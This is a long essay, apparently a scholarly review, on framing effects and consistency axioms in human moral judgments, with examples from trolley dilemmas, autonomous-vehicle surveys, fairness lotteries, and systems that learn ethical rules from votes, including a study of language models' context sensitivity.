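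The participants can be defended in two ways. First, both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone might think them equally good and let the wording break the tie, which violates no axiom. But then about half of the participants would have to be indifferent. Second, the wordings may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400. Someone who reads it as "at least 200", and reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400", has good reason to like the certain programme better under the first wording than under the second. McDonald and colleagues accept that critics dispute whether such wordings are equivalent, and reply that one would have to settle this case by case.

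Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the wording of trolley dilemmas in which neither option is a gamble. More people agreed to act when the dilemma was worded in terms of saving than in terms of killing. But they report that the effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear".

McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 146 experiments on moral judgment, which had 49,564 participants in total. In experiments that gave each wording to a separate group, the average difference between positive and negative wordings was 0.50 standard deviations. If people split evenly between two options under one wording, a difference of this size means that about 70 per cent would favour one of them under the other wording. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result was about 1.2 standard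 deviations, so it overstates the usual effect of wording.

Even the average is probably too high. Small experiments with weak effects are scarce in the published record, and many results only just reach statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical results that would make the record symmetrical. This lowered the average to 0.22, enough to turn an even split into roughly 60 to 40. Because the added results are hypothetical, 0.22 is only a rough estimate.

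The effect was about as large when lives were at stake as when they were not. But of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or from versions of it with a different catastrophe or number of lives. There is good evidence that wording affects choices between a certain rescue and a gamble, but much less evidence that it affects choices in other moral dilemmas.

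### A fuller text and a different question

Kusev and colleagues argue that the usual trolley text is one-sided. It spells out that if the participant acts, the lone workman will die and the five will be saved, but not that if she does nothing, the lone workman will live and the five will die. In their experiment, 299 people each read one of eight versions, which varied the text (the usual one or a fuller one that added the missing consequences), the setting (trolley or footbridge) and the means (a switch or a push). The setting made no significant difference. The table shows how many people chose to save the five, which Kusev and colleagues count as the rational choice.

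| Means | Usual text | Fuller text |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 35 of 77 (45%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Push | 8 of 83 (10%) | 53 of 69 (77%) |
| Both | 43 of 160 (27%) | 116 of 139 (83%) |

This shift is larger than Tversky and Kahneman's, but the fuller text also came with a different question. People who read the usual text said whether acting was appropriate. People who read the fuller text chose the more appropriate of two options, sacrificing one workman to save five or sacrificing five to save one. Someone who thinks that both are inappropriate, but that losing five is worse, would answer no to the first question and save the five in the second without changing her ranking.

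The new options are not neutral either. In the example that Kusev and colleagues print, the options leave out the means and describe doing nothing as sacrificing five people. Many people who refuse to push would object that a bystander who does nothing does not sacrifice anyone. The experiment also cannot show whether the added consequences or the new question caused the shift, because no participant saw the usual text with the new question or the fuller text with the old one.

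Kusev and colleagues also used their results to argue against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people who approve of pushing must first overcome an emotional reaction, which slows them down. They found the delay with the usual text but not with the fuller one. But only eight people who read the usual text approved of pushing, so the experiment gives little evidence about how long such people take.

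Changing a single word in the question can change people's answers. *Wording effects in moral judgments* describes an experiment in which people read 15 short stories and judged whether an act was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. They were more likely to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. These answers are consistent, because a person can act wrongly without deserving blame, and procedure invariance applies only to questions that ask for the same judgment.

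### Choosing, rating and matching

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) set out to ask equivalent questions in different ways. Across six studies with 719 participants, they compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through some mechanism, to save a few. A poster by the same team, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives figures for dilemmas in which a brutal direct killing saved 100 people and an indirect killing saved five.

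Participants chose the act that was more right, rated each act, or did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number of lives. Suppose the question is how many people a direct killing would have to save to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. An answer of 20 implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect one, since 20 would be enough for a tie, while an answer of 500 implies that it is less right.

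The table shows how often the direct killing that saved 100 came out as more right.

| Participants | Choosing | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 people, one task each | 60% | – | 92% |
| 93 people, one task each | – | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, matching and one other task | 54% | 52% | 86% |

Choosing and rating gave nearly the same results, while matching favoured the direct killing much more often. The students did the two tasks about two weeks apart. On average, their answers differed by 33 percentage points, so they must have reversed their judgment on at least a third of the pairs. Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain this, because it would not push answers so strongly in one direction. Although individuals reversed their judgments, participants as a group favoured the direct killing under every method, if only narrowly when they chose or rated.

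Matching probably makes people think more about the number of lives, because they have to supply a number. It also has no good answer for someone who believes that no number of lives could make a brutal killing as acceptable as an indirect one. She can pick the indirect killing in a choice, but a matching task requires her to write a number, and any number below 100 counts in favour of the direct killing. Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot to suit the task. Some participants may instead have had a settled view that the matching task did not let them express.

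Landy and colleagues also compared people who saw one kind of killing with people who saw both, using 305 participants in total. Those who saw only one gave the direct killing an average rating of 0.13 and the indirect killing 1.32. Those who saw both gave them 0.59 and 0.50. The change is statistically significant, and the 2024 article reports the same reversal when the same people rated the acts both ways. But a gap of 0.09 is tiny when the standard deviation is almost 3, so in this experiment seeing both acts mostly removed the advantage of the indirect killing.

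This is also weaker evidence than the matching results against a fixed ranking because, as with the two dictionaries, someone who sees and rates only one option has not ranked it against the other.

The methods also give different results for medical treatments. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people in three studies to compare pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. People gave effectiveness more priority when matching than when choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other.

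Policy based on public opinion could depend on how the public is asked. A health service that asked people to match treatments would conclude that they would give up a lot of comfort for a more effective drug. If it asked them to choose between treatments, it would conclude that they would give up less, and neither answer is obviously the public's real view.

### Passenger or pedestrian

In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine riding in a self-driving car that is about to hit ten pedestrians. The car can stay on course and kill them, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. As Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) recount in *Autonomous Vehicles*, most people thought it morally better for the car to swerve, but they wanted to buy a car that would protect its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because the world would be safer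 if everyone bought cars that swerve, but each buyer has a strong incentive not to.

This gap between judging and buying does not violate procedure invariance, because the two questions are not equivalent. For example, a person can think a tax is fair and still hope to avoid paying it.

Martin and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the text described the crash only from inside the car. In their first experiment, 300 people read one of two texts. In one, the reader was the passenger, and in the other, the reader could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In other versions of both texts, a stranger called Sam took the reader's place. Participants rated the morality of a car that swerves and a car that stays on course, each on a ten-point scale, and divided an imaginary £50,000 between the two cars. The table shows the average lead of the swerving car.

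| Text | Moral rating | Money, reader in the crash | Money, Sam in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger only | 1.21 | −£10,040 | £10,640 |
| Passenger or pedestrian | 5.00 | £30,027 | £32,813 |

After the first text, people who imagined themselves in the crash spent more on the protective car, which stays on course, although participants on average rated the swerving car as more moral. After the second text, both the ratings and the spending favoured the swerving car. A second experiment gave similar results. The budget forced everyone to spend all the money, so participants in a third experiment said how willing they were to buy each car and to ride in it. They leaned towards the protective car after the first text and towards the swerving car after the second.

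If the two texts describe the same choice, these results violate description invariance. Martin and colleagues plausibly argue that the texts do, since everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian at times and the second text only reminds people of this.

But the stakes differ between the two texts. In the first, the reader will certainly die if the car swerves and survive if it does not. In the second, she doesn't know which position she will be in. Someone who cares a lot about her own survival could prefer the protective car in the first and the swerving car in the second without changing her values.

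Martin and colleagues reply that the reader has an even chance of being a passenger or a pedestrian, so self-interest favours neither car. But the text gives no odds. A reader who assumes she is equally likely to be any of the eleven people has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car swerves and a 10 in 11 chance if it stays on course. She is in the same position as Harsanyi's impartial observer, and her own safety is a reason to prefer the swerving car.

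Selfishness cannot explain everything, because the second text also raised the swerving car's lead by about £22,000 when Sam was in the crash. Readers may have sympathised with whichever person the text singled out, who in the first text was always the passenger.

Someone who buys a car decides what will happen to her as its passenger, but her safety as a pedestrian depends on the cars that other people buy. She could consider both positions and still buy a car that protects its passengers, while hoping that other people's cars swerve to avoid pedestrians. People who read the second text seem to have answered the question about buying as if they were setting a rule for every car, including the ones that might hit them. That is a different choice from buying one car, so it is not surprising that their answers agreed with their moral judgments.

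A follow-up in the journal *Decision*, *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios* (2025), found that when the text gave only one point of view, people made more utilitarian judgments if they also solved anagrams, either before or after reading the scenario. When the text gave every point of view, their judgments were utilitarian with or without the anagrams. This influence is much harder to justify, because solving an anagram doesn't change who would die in a crash and so cannot be a reason to judge the crash differently.

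### Judging the same crash from each side

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people what a car should do rather than which car they would buy. In the last of their seven studies, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each judged 28 crashes three times, first as an observer, then as a passenger and a pedestrian in random order. Some had five seconds for each decision and others a minute. The table shows how often they sacrificed the pedestrians.

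| Time allowed | As a pedestrian | As an observer | As a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds | 32% | 39% | 55% |
| One minute | 43% | 50% | 58% |

The same people judged the same crashes from each side, so these averages show that individuals changed their answers. They must have changed at least 15 per cent of their decisions between the pedestrian's position and the passenger's when they had a minute, and at least 23 per cent when they had five seconds.

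A person who thinks everyone is entitled to give extra weight to their own life will have one ranking as a passenger and another as a pedestrian, and each may satisfy the axioms. But participants were choosing the more appropriate outcome for a car, which cannot follow both rankings in the same crash. Asking people to answer as observers may not solve this problem. In the six online studies, observers' answers did not differ significantly from passengers', and Frank and colleagues suggest this is because most participants often travelled by car.

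The passenger's seat also affected people's choices. In a study with 302 people, a self-driving car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Among participants who imagined being the passenger, 18 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian when the picture showed the passenger in the front seat, compared with 45 per cent when the passenger was in the back. The front seat was on the driver's side, but the car had no steering wheel and the passenger could not control it. Frank and colleagues think people still held the passenger in front more responsible. If so, participants responded to a feature they would probably call irrelevant on reflection.

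Another result from Frank and colleagues shows how easily experimenters can misread such answers. In one study, people were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who used a crosswalk, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers then noticed that the red light in the picture could have been meant for the car. In the Danish study, they drew a green light for the car and red lights for the pedestrian, and people became much more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian who broke the rules. The earlier participants may have had the same moral views but thought the red light was for the car.

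### Adding details to a dilemma for language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, the computer programs behind chatbots. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas in which one act follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. The researchers then changed the surrounding story while keeping the two acts and the core outcomes the same.

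In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading for help. In a third, the hostages are the reader's own family. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in how often models and people chose to break the rule.

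| Change to the story | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Vivid suffering | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Victims close to the reader | 5.3 | 12.2 |

The models' figures come from 108 dilemmas, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points. Models that usually kept to the rules shifted about as much as the others. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same cases as people.

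Only the added suffering resembles a change of wording, since a reader could already have guessed that hostages would be terrified. The added benefits are new information, because the original story doesn't say that killing the leader would prevent further crimes. Making the hostages the reader's family changes the circumstances, and many people believe they owe more to their family than to strangers. A reader whose answer changes because of the added benefits or the family tie can still have a single consistent ranking.

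Sauter and Schirmer put each version of a dilemma to each model 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options, and averaged the answers. Averaging keeps the form of the question from distorting the comparison, but we cannot tell from the averages whether the form alone would change a model's answer. They acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift might have occurred with any extra detail. This is less likely for the family version, which was on average only one or two words longer than the original.

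Adjusting the internal activity of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while it answered could also make the shifts larger or smaller. This lowered the model's scores on other tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. The method can make a model respond less to a hostage's screams or more to a family tie, but someone still has to decide which of these should affect the answer.

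## Autonomous vehicles and the option of treating everyone equally

The vehicle experiments by Bonnefon, Martin and their colleagues were mainly about whether a car should protect its passenger. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, a much larger study, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) also varied the age, sex, social status and other characteristics of the people a car could spare. They collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes in each of 13 such scenarios per session.

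The dilemmas varied in nine respects: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Awad and colleagues estimated the influence of each by comparing how often characters with different features survived, averaging over everything else. For age,

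effect = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old).

If visitors spared the young 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent of the time, the estimated effect of age would be 0.5. The estimate would be the same whether every visitor favoured the young three times out of four, or half always spared the young and the other half ignored age, so it doesn't show how many people want age to count at all.

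The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women and fit people were weaker.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that a forced choice between two groups can hardly reveal a wish for equality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each feature except species. Some participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, while the rest could also choose to treat both equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

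Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made this result more likely, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried to rule out this explanation in a second study of 843 people, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now wanted them to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

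They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each of the nine features after making their 13 choices. The midpoint meant that the feature should make no difference. For species, number, age and lawfulness, the final positions were clearly skewed to one side, and the midpoint was not the most common position. It was the most common for sex, fitness, action and whether the victims were pedestrians, which fits the weak preferences in the original results. The sliders clearly differed from the choices only for social status, where people had favoured high-status characters when choosing but set the slider to the midpoint.

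Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. However, the pattern was similar among those who moved the slider in question. In both teams' data, equality is the most common answer for sex, fitness and status when people can choose it. The two datasets differ on age, where the answer seems to depend on the method.

### The odds between the first two options

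Bigman and Gray's result need not violate any axiom, although it looks like a dramatic reversal. Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last will save women if the only alternative is saving men, but will choose equal treatment whenever it is an option. These choices satisfy both contraction and expansion consistency.

Luce's rule also allows a new option to be extremely popular. If saving men has a weight of 1 and saving women a weight of 7.1, equal treatment needs a weight of about 379 to attract 97.9 per cent of people. The rule does not allow the new option to change the odds between saving women and saving men. The table scales the reported percentages up to 10,000 people, but the split among the 210 who reject equal treatment is invented.

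| Options | Save women | Save men | Treat equally | Women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 8,770 | 1,230 | – | 7.1 to 1 |
| Equality allowed, odds unchanged | 184 | 26 | 9,790 | 7.1 to 1 |
| Equality allowed, odds changed | 120 | 90 | 9,790 | 1.3 to 1 |

The last row violates Luce's rule, but everyone in it could have a fixed ranking. In that case, 8,650 of the 9,790 people who put equality first would save women if they had to choose, and 1,140 would save men. Adding the other 210 people's choices gives the totals in the first row, without anyone changing their mind about women and men.

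Regularity holds no matter how the 210 people divide. It would fail only if adding the option of treating everyone equally raised the number choosing to save women above 8,770 or the number choosing to save men above 1,230.

In the actual study, only about 26 of the 1,223 people who could choose equal treatment rejected it on the question about gender. If 23 of them saved women and 3 saved men, the odds would be 7.7 to 1. If 3 of those 23 had saved men instead, the odds would be 3.3 to 1. With so few people, the question can hardly test Luce's rule. The question about age is a better test, because about a fifth of participants rejected equal treatment on it.

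### What equal treatment tells a car to do

If an autonomous car must hit either a woman or a man, an instruction to treat them equally does not determine which way it should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose equality want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics should not influence the decision. The car would still need a rule for deciding whom to hit.

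Several rules are impartial in this sense. If the woman is in the car's path, she dies under a rule against swerving, while a random choice gives her and the man equal chances of survival. A car could also stay on course in one crash and swerve in the next, so that whether she survives depends on what it did in the previous crash.

Some of these rules need to be combined with another. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight on, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule against swerving kills both, and a random choice among the three directions has a one in three chance of doing so. Saving as many people as possible rules out going straight on but does not decide between left and right. A car could combine this rule with random choice by picking left or right at random.

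Paulo and colleagues asked 102 participants nine questions each to find out which rules people accept. The possible victims were a woman and a man, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. For each pair, participants could choose to kill one, kill the other, or follow an impartial rule (inaction, random choice or alternation).

| Questions | Chose the impartial rule |
|---|---|
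| Rule was inaction | 76% |
| Rule was random choice | 67% |
| Rule was alternation | 61% |
| Woman or man | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Because the same people answered every question, at least 15 per cent of the answers must have changed when alternation replaced inaction. This violates no axiom, because a participant may rank inaction above saving the doctor, and saving the doctor above alternation. The experiment also cannot test Luce's rule, since nobody had to choose between the victims without a third option.

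The 41 per cent for age is much lower than in Bigman and Gray's studies, where 77 per cent chose equality with the original wording and 61 per cent with the revised wording. The samples differed, but some people may like the idea of treating children and the elderly equally while disliking every specific way of doing it.

Inaction is also a peculiar third option because, in any single crash, staying on course kills whoever is in the way, which is the same result as one of the other two options. It differs only when applied as a rule across many crashes, or in why a particular person dies. Someone who chooses it must think such differences matter.

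### Diamond's objection and Broome's reply

Random choice raises a problem for the independence axiom. In 1967 Diamond used a choice of this kind to criticise Harsanyi's theorem for assuming independence. Suppose sparing the woman and sparing the man are equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a fair coin between them is no better than simply sparing the woman. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the man "a fair shake".

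Anyone who prefers the toss to both possible results violates independence. The proof uses a lottery that spares the woman with probability 3/4 and the man with probability 1/4.

- She prefers the toss to sparing the man. Mix each of these half and half with sparing the woman. The toss becomes the three-quarters lottery, and sparing the man becomes the toss. By independence, she must prefer the three-quarters lottery to the toss.
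- She also prefers the toss to sparing the woman. Mix each of these half and half with the toss. The toss stays as it is, and sparing the woman becomes the three-quarters lottery. By independence, she must prefer the toss to the three-quarters lottery.

She cannot have both preferences. The proof doesn't assume that the two results are equally good, so it also applies to someone who would spare the woman if forced to choose.

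Many of Bigman and Gray's participants would be in this position if they understood equal treatment as a coin toss. In the forced choice, 12.3 per cent saved men. If indifferent participants picked at random, at most 24.6 per cent were indifferent, so at least 75.4 per cent preferred to save women. Only 2.1 per cent of the other group rejected equal treatment. Assuming the groups were alike, at least 73 per cent of participants preferred saving women to saving men but preferred equal treatment to both.

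They may not have been thinking of a coin toss. If women and men are equally likely to be in the car's path, a rule against swerving also spares each group half the time. But people could prefer that rule to always sparing women because they object to a car swerving into anyone, rather than because they value equal chances.

Broome replies to Diamond by describing the outcomes more fully, as he does with Maurice's holidays. If the car simply spares the woman, the man dies without having had a chance. If he loses a fair toss, he also dies, but nobody has treated him unfairly. Broome thinks unfairness makes an outcome worse, so it is a justifier, and the two deaths therefore count as different outcomes. On this description, the toss is not a mixture of sparing the woman outright and sparing the man outright, so independence does not require it to be exactly as good as those options.

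For example, suppose a death scores −1 and unfairness scores −0.1. Sparing either person without a coin toss scores −1.1, and tossing the coin scores −1 whichever way it lands. Someone who maximises the average score prefers the toss and satisfies the independence axiom.

This also explains why she should accept the result. If only the identity of the survivor mattered and she preferred a toss to either result, she would want to toss again every time the coin landed. But once the man has had his chance in a fair toss, sparing the woman is no longer unfair to him.

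Like redescribing the bystander's options, this reply has a drawback, because independence now applies to prospects that nobody could arrange, such as a certainty that the woman will survive by winning a fair toss. The reply also depends on the moral claim that unfairness is bad in itself, which a utilitarian who counts only deaths would reject. If that claim is false, the toss has no advantage and Diamond's preference is a mistake.

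People also favour equal chances in crashes where one outcome seems clearly better. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments about cars that could save either one life or many. Participants showed robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival. The preference persisted across framings and when participants could choose other probabilistic rules.

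Tossing a coin to be fair leads to more deaths on average in these cases. If one passenger is in the car and n pedestrians are in the road, saving the pedestrians results in one death. A coin toss results in (n + 1)/2 deaths on average, which is (n − 1)/2 more. With five pedestrians, the toss adds two deaths on average, and with 101 it adds 50. On Broome's approach, the toss is justified only if the unfairness it avoids is at least as bad as those extra deaths. Anyone who would toss the coin however many pedestrians there were must think that the unfairness grows with the size of the group, or agree with Taurek that the numbers do not count.

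This support for equal chances is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's results, in which equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives. The 50:50 rule also settles whether a car may favour its own passengers, which might explain part of its appeal.

### Learning a rule from pairwise votes

These findings matter for building a car that follows the public's moral views. A car can't poll people during a crash, so it needs a model that predicts how they would vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early model of this kind from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people.

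They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it involved and whether they were crossing legally. A voter's weights, β, determine an average utility for each outcome x, namely β·x, the weighted sum of its features. The voter's utility on a given occasion varies randomly around this average. The probability that she chooses x over z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

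where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is higher by 1, for example, she chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

The researchers estimated weights for every voter and averaged them into one set. In a crash, the car would choose the available outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights. Its choice matched the result of a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the individual models may still have been wrong. Each voter had made only about 14 choices, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, even 30 choices per voter led to the correct winner just 84.3 per cent of the time.

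The model assumes that features contribute separately, which a holist would deny, and that a voter's weights stay the same. It also assumes what Noothigattu and colleagues call consistency, meaning that removing some options does not change the probability of any ranking of the rest. They relate this to Luce's axiom, but it is weaker because it allows the odds between two options to change when other options are removed. It still implies regularity, and so excludes attraction effects.

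They also wanted the car's own choices to be consistent, in a sense they call stability. Let f(A) be the options that the voting rule selects from a menu A, and let B be a smaller menu drawn from A. Stability requires that

f(A) ∩ B = f(B) whenever f(A) ∩ B is not empty.

This condition combines contraction and expansion consistency. Voting rules can easily violate it. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, x beats y by 6 to 5. If u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed her ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under their model of voters, because the winner is always the option with the highest average utility.

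Their car would therefore satisfy the axioms even if the voters did not. But it would turn weak preferences into strict rules. If the averaged weights favoured women even slightly, the car would spare the woman in every crash where nothing else differed. Most people would rather the car ignored the victims' sex, but a forced choice between two victims does not let them say so.

Asking more such questions might not help. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) point out that equal treatment and proportionality are properties of a whole decision rule, so the right choice in one crash under either principle can depend on what the car does in others.

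Suppose a voter considers two crashes, each involving a woman and a man, and wants the car to spare one woman and one man in total. She ranks the two rules that do this above the two that spare the same sex twice. If someone asks her about one crash by itself, her ranking supports neither answer. She may say "the woman" both times because she has to answer. A model that treats her answers as her actual preferences will recommend sparing two women, one of the rules she likes least. If she instead says "the woman" once and "the man" once, she will look inconsistent, although she has a complete and transitive ranking of the four rules. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal some such priorities, even when the learning method allows for them. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

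People's answers to the same question can also change from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. Among the 52 people analysed in the larger study, participants almost always repeated their answers for the three easy pairs. For the three controversial pairs, 12 to 14 per cent of answers differed from the participant's more common choice. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

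Carelessness probably doesn't explain why people changed their minds, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their minds more often when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority, which is roughly what a model with random utilities predicts. Changing their minds violates no axiom if they think the two patients have equal claims.

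Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs. The disagreement would matter in a system that decides who gets a kidney, but roughly half of it came from having too few answers per session. Even models fitted to answers generated from a fixed rule agreed only about 88 to 90 per cent of the time.

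Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging over many voters to cancel out much of the noise in individual answers. That is plausible for random changes of mind, but not for distortions that push everyone in the same direction, as a missing option might. Lasting changes of mind are also a problem. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, some people changed their preferences completely partway through a survey. When patients had many features, choosing each new question based on earlier answers then worked no better than choosing questions at random, and sometimes worse, because the early answers were out of date.

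### Pooling judgments from different contexts

More recent systems try to learn how moral judgments vary with the circumstances. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 variations on each of six acts, including euthanasia, killing to protect someone and lying out of self-interest. They asked 101 people whether they blamed the act, supported it or were neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 per cent supported him and 18 per cent blamed him.

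For each act, the system groups scenarios that received similar patterns of judgment. A language model then lists features that the scenarios in a group share, and the system learns how much weight to give each feature when it assigns a new scenario to a group. Its predictions matched the most common human judgment about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that judged the scenarios directly. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33 per cent, so those models are a weak baseline. The listed features can also be wrong. For the farmer's case, they included "armed attacker", although the scenario does not say that the stranger had a weapon or attacked anyone.

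Context here means the circumstances of the act, so this variation does not conflict with the axioms. Participants judged one act at a time, so the system cannot learn from their answers whether a judgment would change if the farmer could also have called the police.

Combining moral views across contexts can cause a different problem. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) consider a machine that gives weight to several ethical theories, perhaps in proportion to how many people accept them. Each theory scores each action, and the machine chooses the action with the highest weighted average score. They argue that the weights should depend on the context. If a machine has little time or computing power, for example, it should give less weight to a theory that relies on predicting consequences. They adjust the weights separately for each action, because a theory may be reliable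 about one action but not another.

This can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. In one example, a small robot in a burning hospital can put out the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, has an initial weight of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, has a weight of 0.4.

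Both theories prefer the left room. But the robot's calculations are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any judgment based on those calculations by 0.1. Only the two-level theory's judgment of the right room keeps its full weight, because it comes from a rule about saving lives. Szabo and Modgil then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1.

| | Left: score | Left: weight | Right: score | Right: weight |
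|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. With the original weights for both rooms, the right room would score only 1.2. It now scores higher than the left room because most of the weight in its score is on the theory that gives both rooms high scores.

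Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with a broad class of methods for adjusting and combining weights. They do not consider it a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because they were more likely to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

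The comparison with Berkeley does little to support choosing the right room. Berkeley's combined figures were misleading about how departments treated applicants, and the separate figures were more informative. By analogy, the robot should trust the separate theories, which all rank the left room higher, over the combined score. A better defence is that these rankings depend on a prediction about the blockade that the robot has good reason to doubt. But then the robot could lower the score of saving the insulin to reflect that doubt. If the doubt were serious enough, the theories would no longer all rank the left room higher, and choosing the right room would not violate the Pareto principle.

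As long as the weights for each action stay fixed, each room has a single score, and the robot satisfies contraction and expansion consistency despite violating the Pareto principle. This changes if the weights depend on what else the robot could do. In another of Szabo and Modgil's examples, a car in a tunnel can drive into three pedestrians or swerve sharply into the wall, which would probably kill its passenger. They suggest that swerving sharply is no longer strictly required if the car can also slide along the wall, injuring the passenger and perhaps seriously injuring one pedestrian. The new option therefore lowers the weight of the utilitarian case for swerving sharply. If the weight falls far enough, the car might rank swerving sharply above driving straight on when those are its only options, but reverse that ranking when it can also slide along the wall.

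## Evidence that moral judgments follow a consistent ranking

It takes many answers to make a case that a person is consistent, although two can be enough to show that she isn't. Guzmán and colleagues collected 42 answers from each of 1,745 American adults about how to end a war. As in the version described earlier, country A is certain to win and can save soldiers on both sides by bombing country B's civilians. Unlike a trolley dilemma, this one allows compromises in which some civilians and some soldiers die.

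Each participant answered 21 scenarios twice. Between two and seven million soldiers were at risk, and saving them all required killing between one and six million civilians. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so the maximum bombing always minimised total deaths. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the other 15 also offered at least one compromise. Participants were asked to answer with what they felt was right, even if it differed from what they thought was right.

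In one set of 21, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. The other set changed one of these facts. For 845 participants the civilians had supported the war, and for 900 the soldiers had volunteered.

### A violation in two wars

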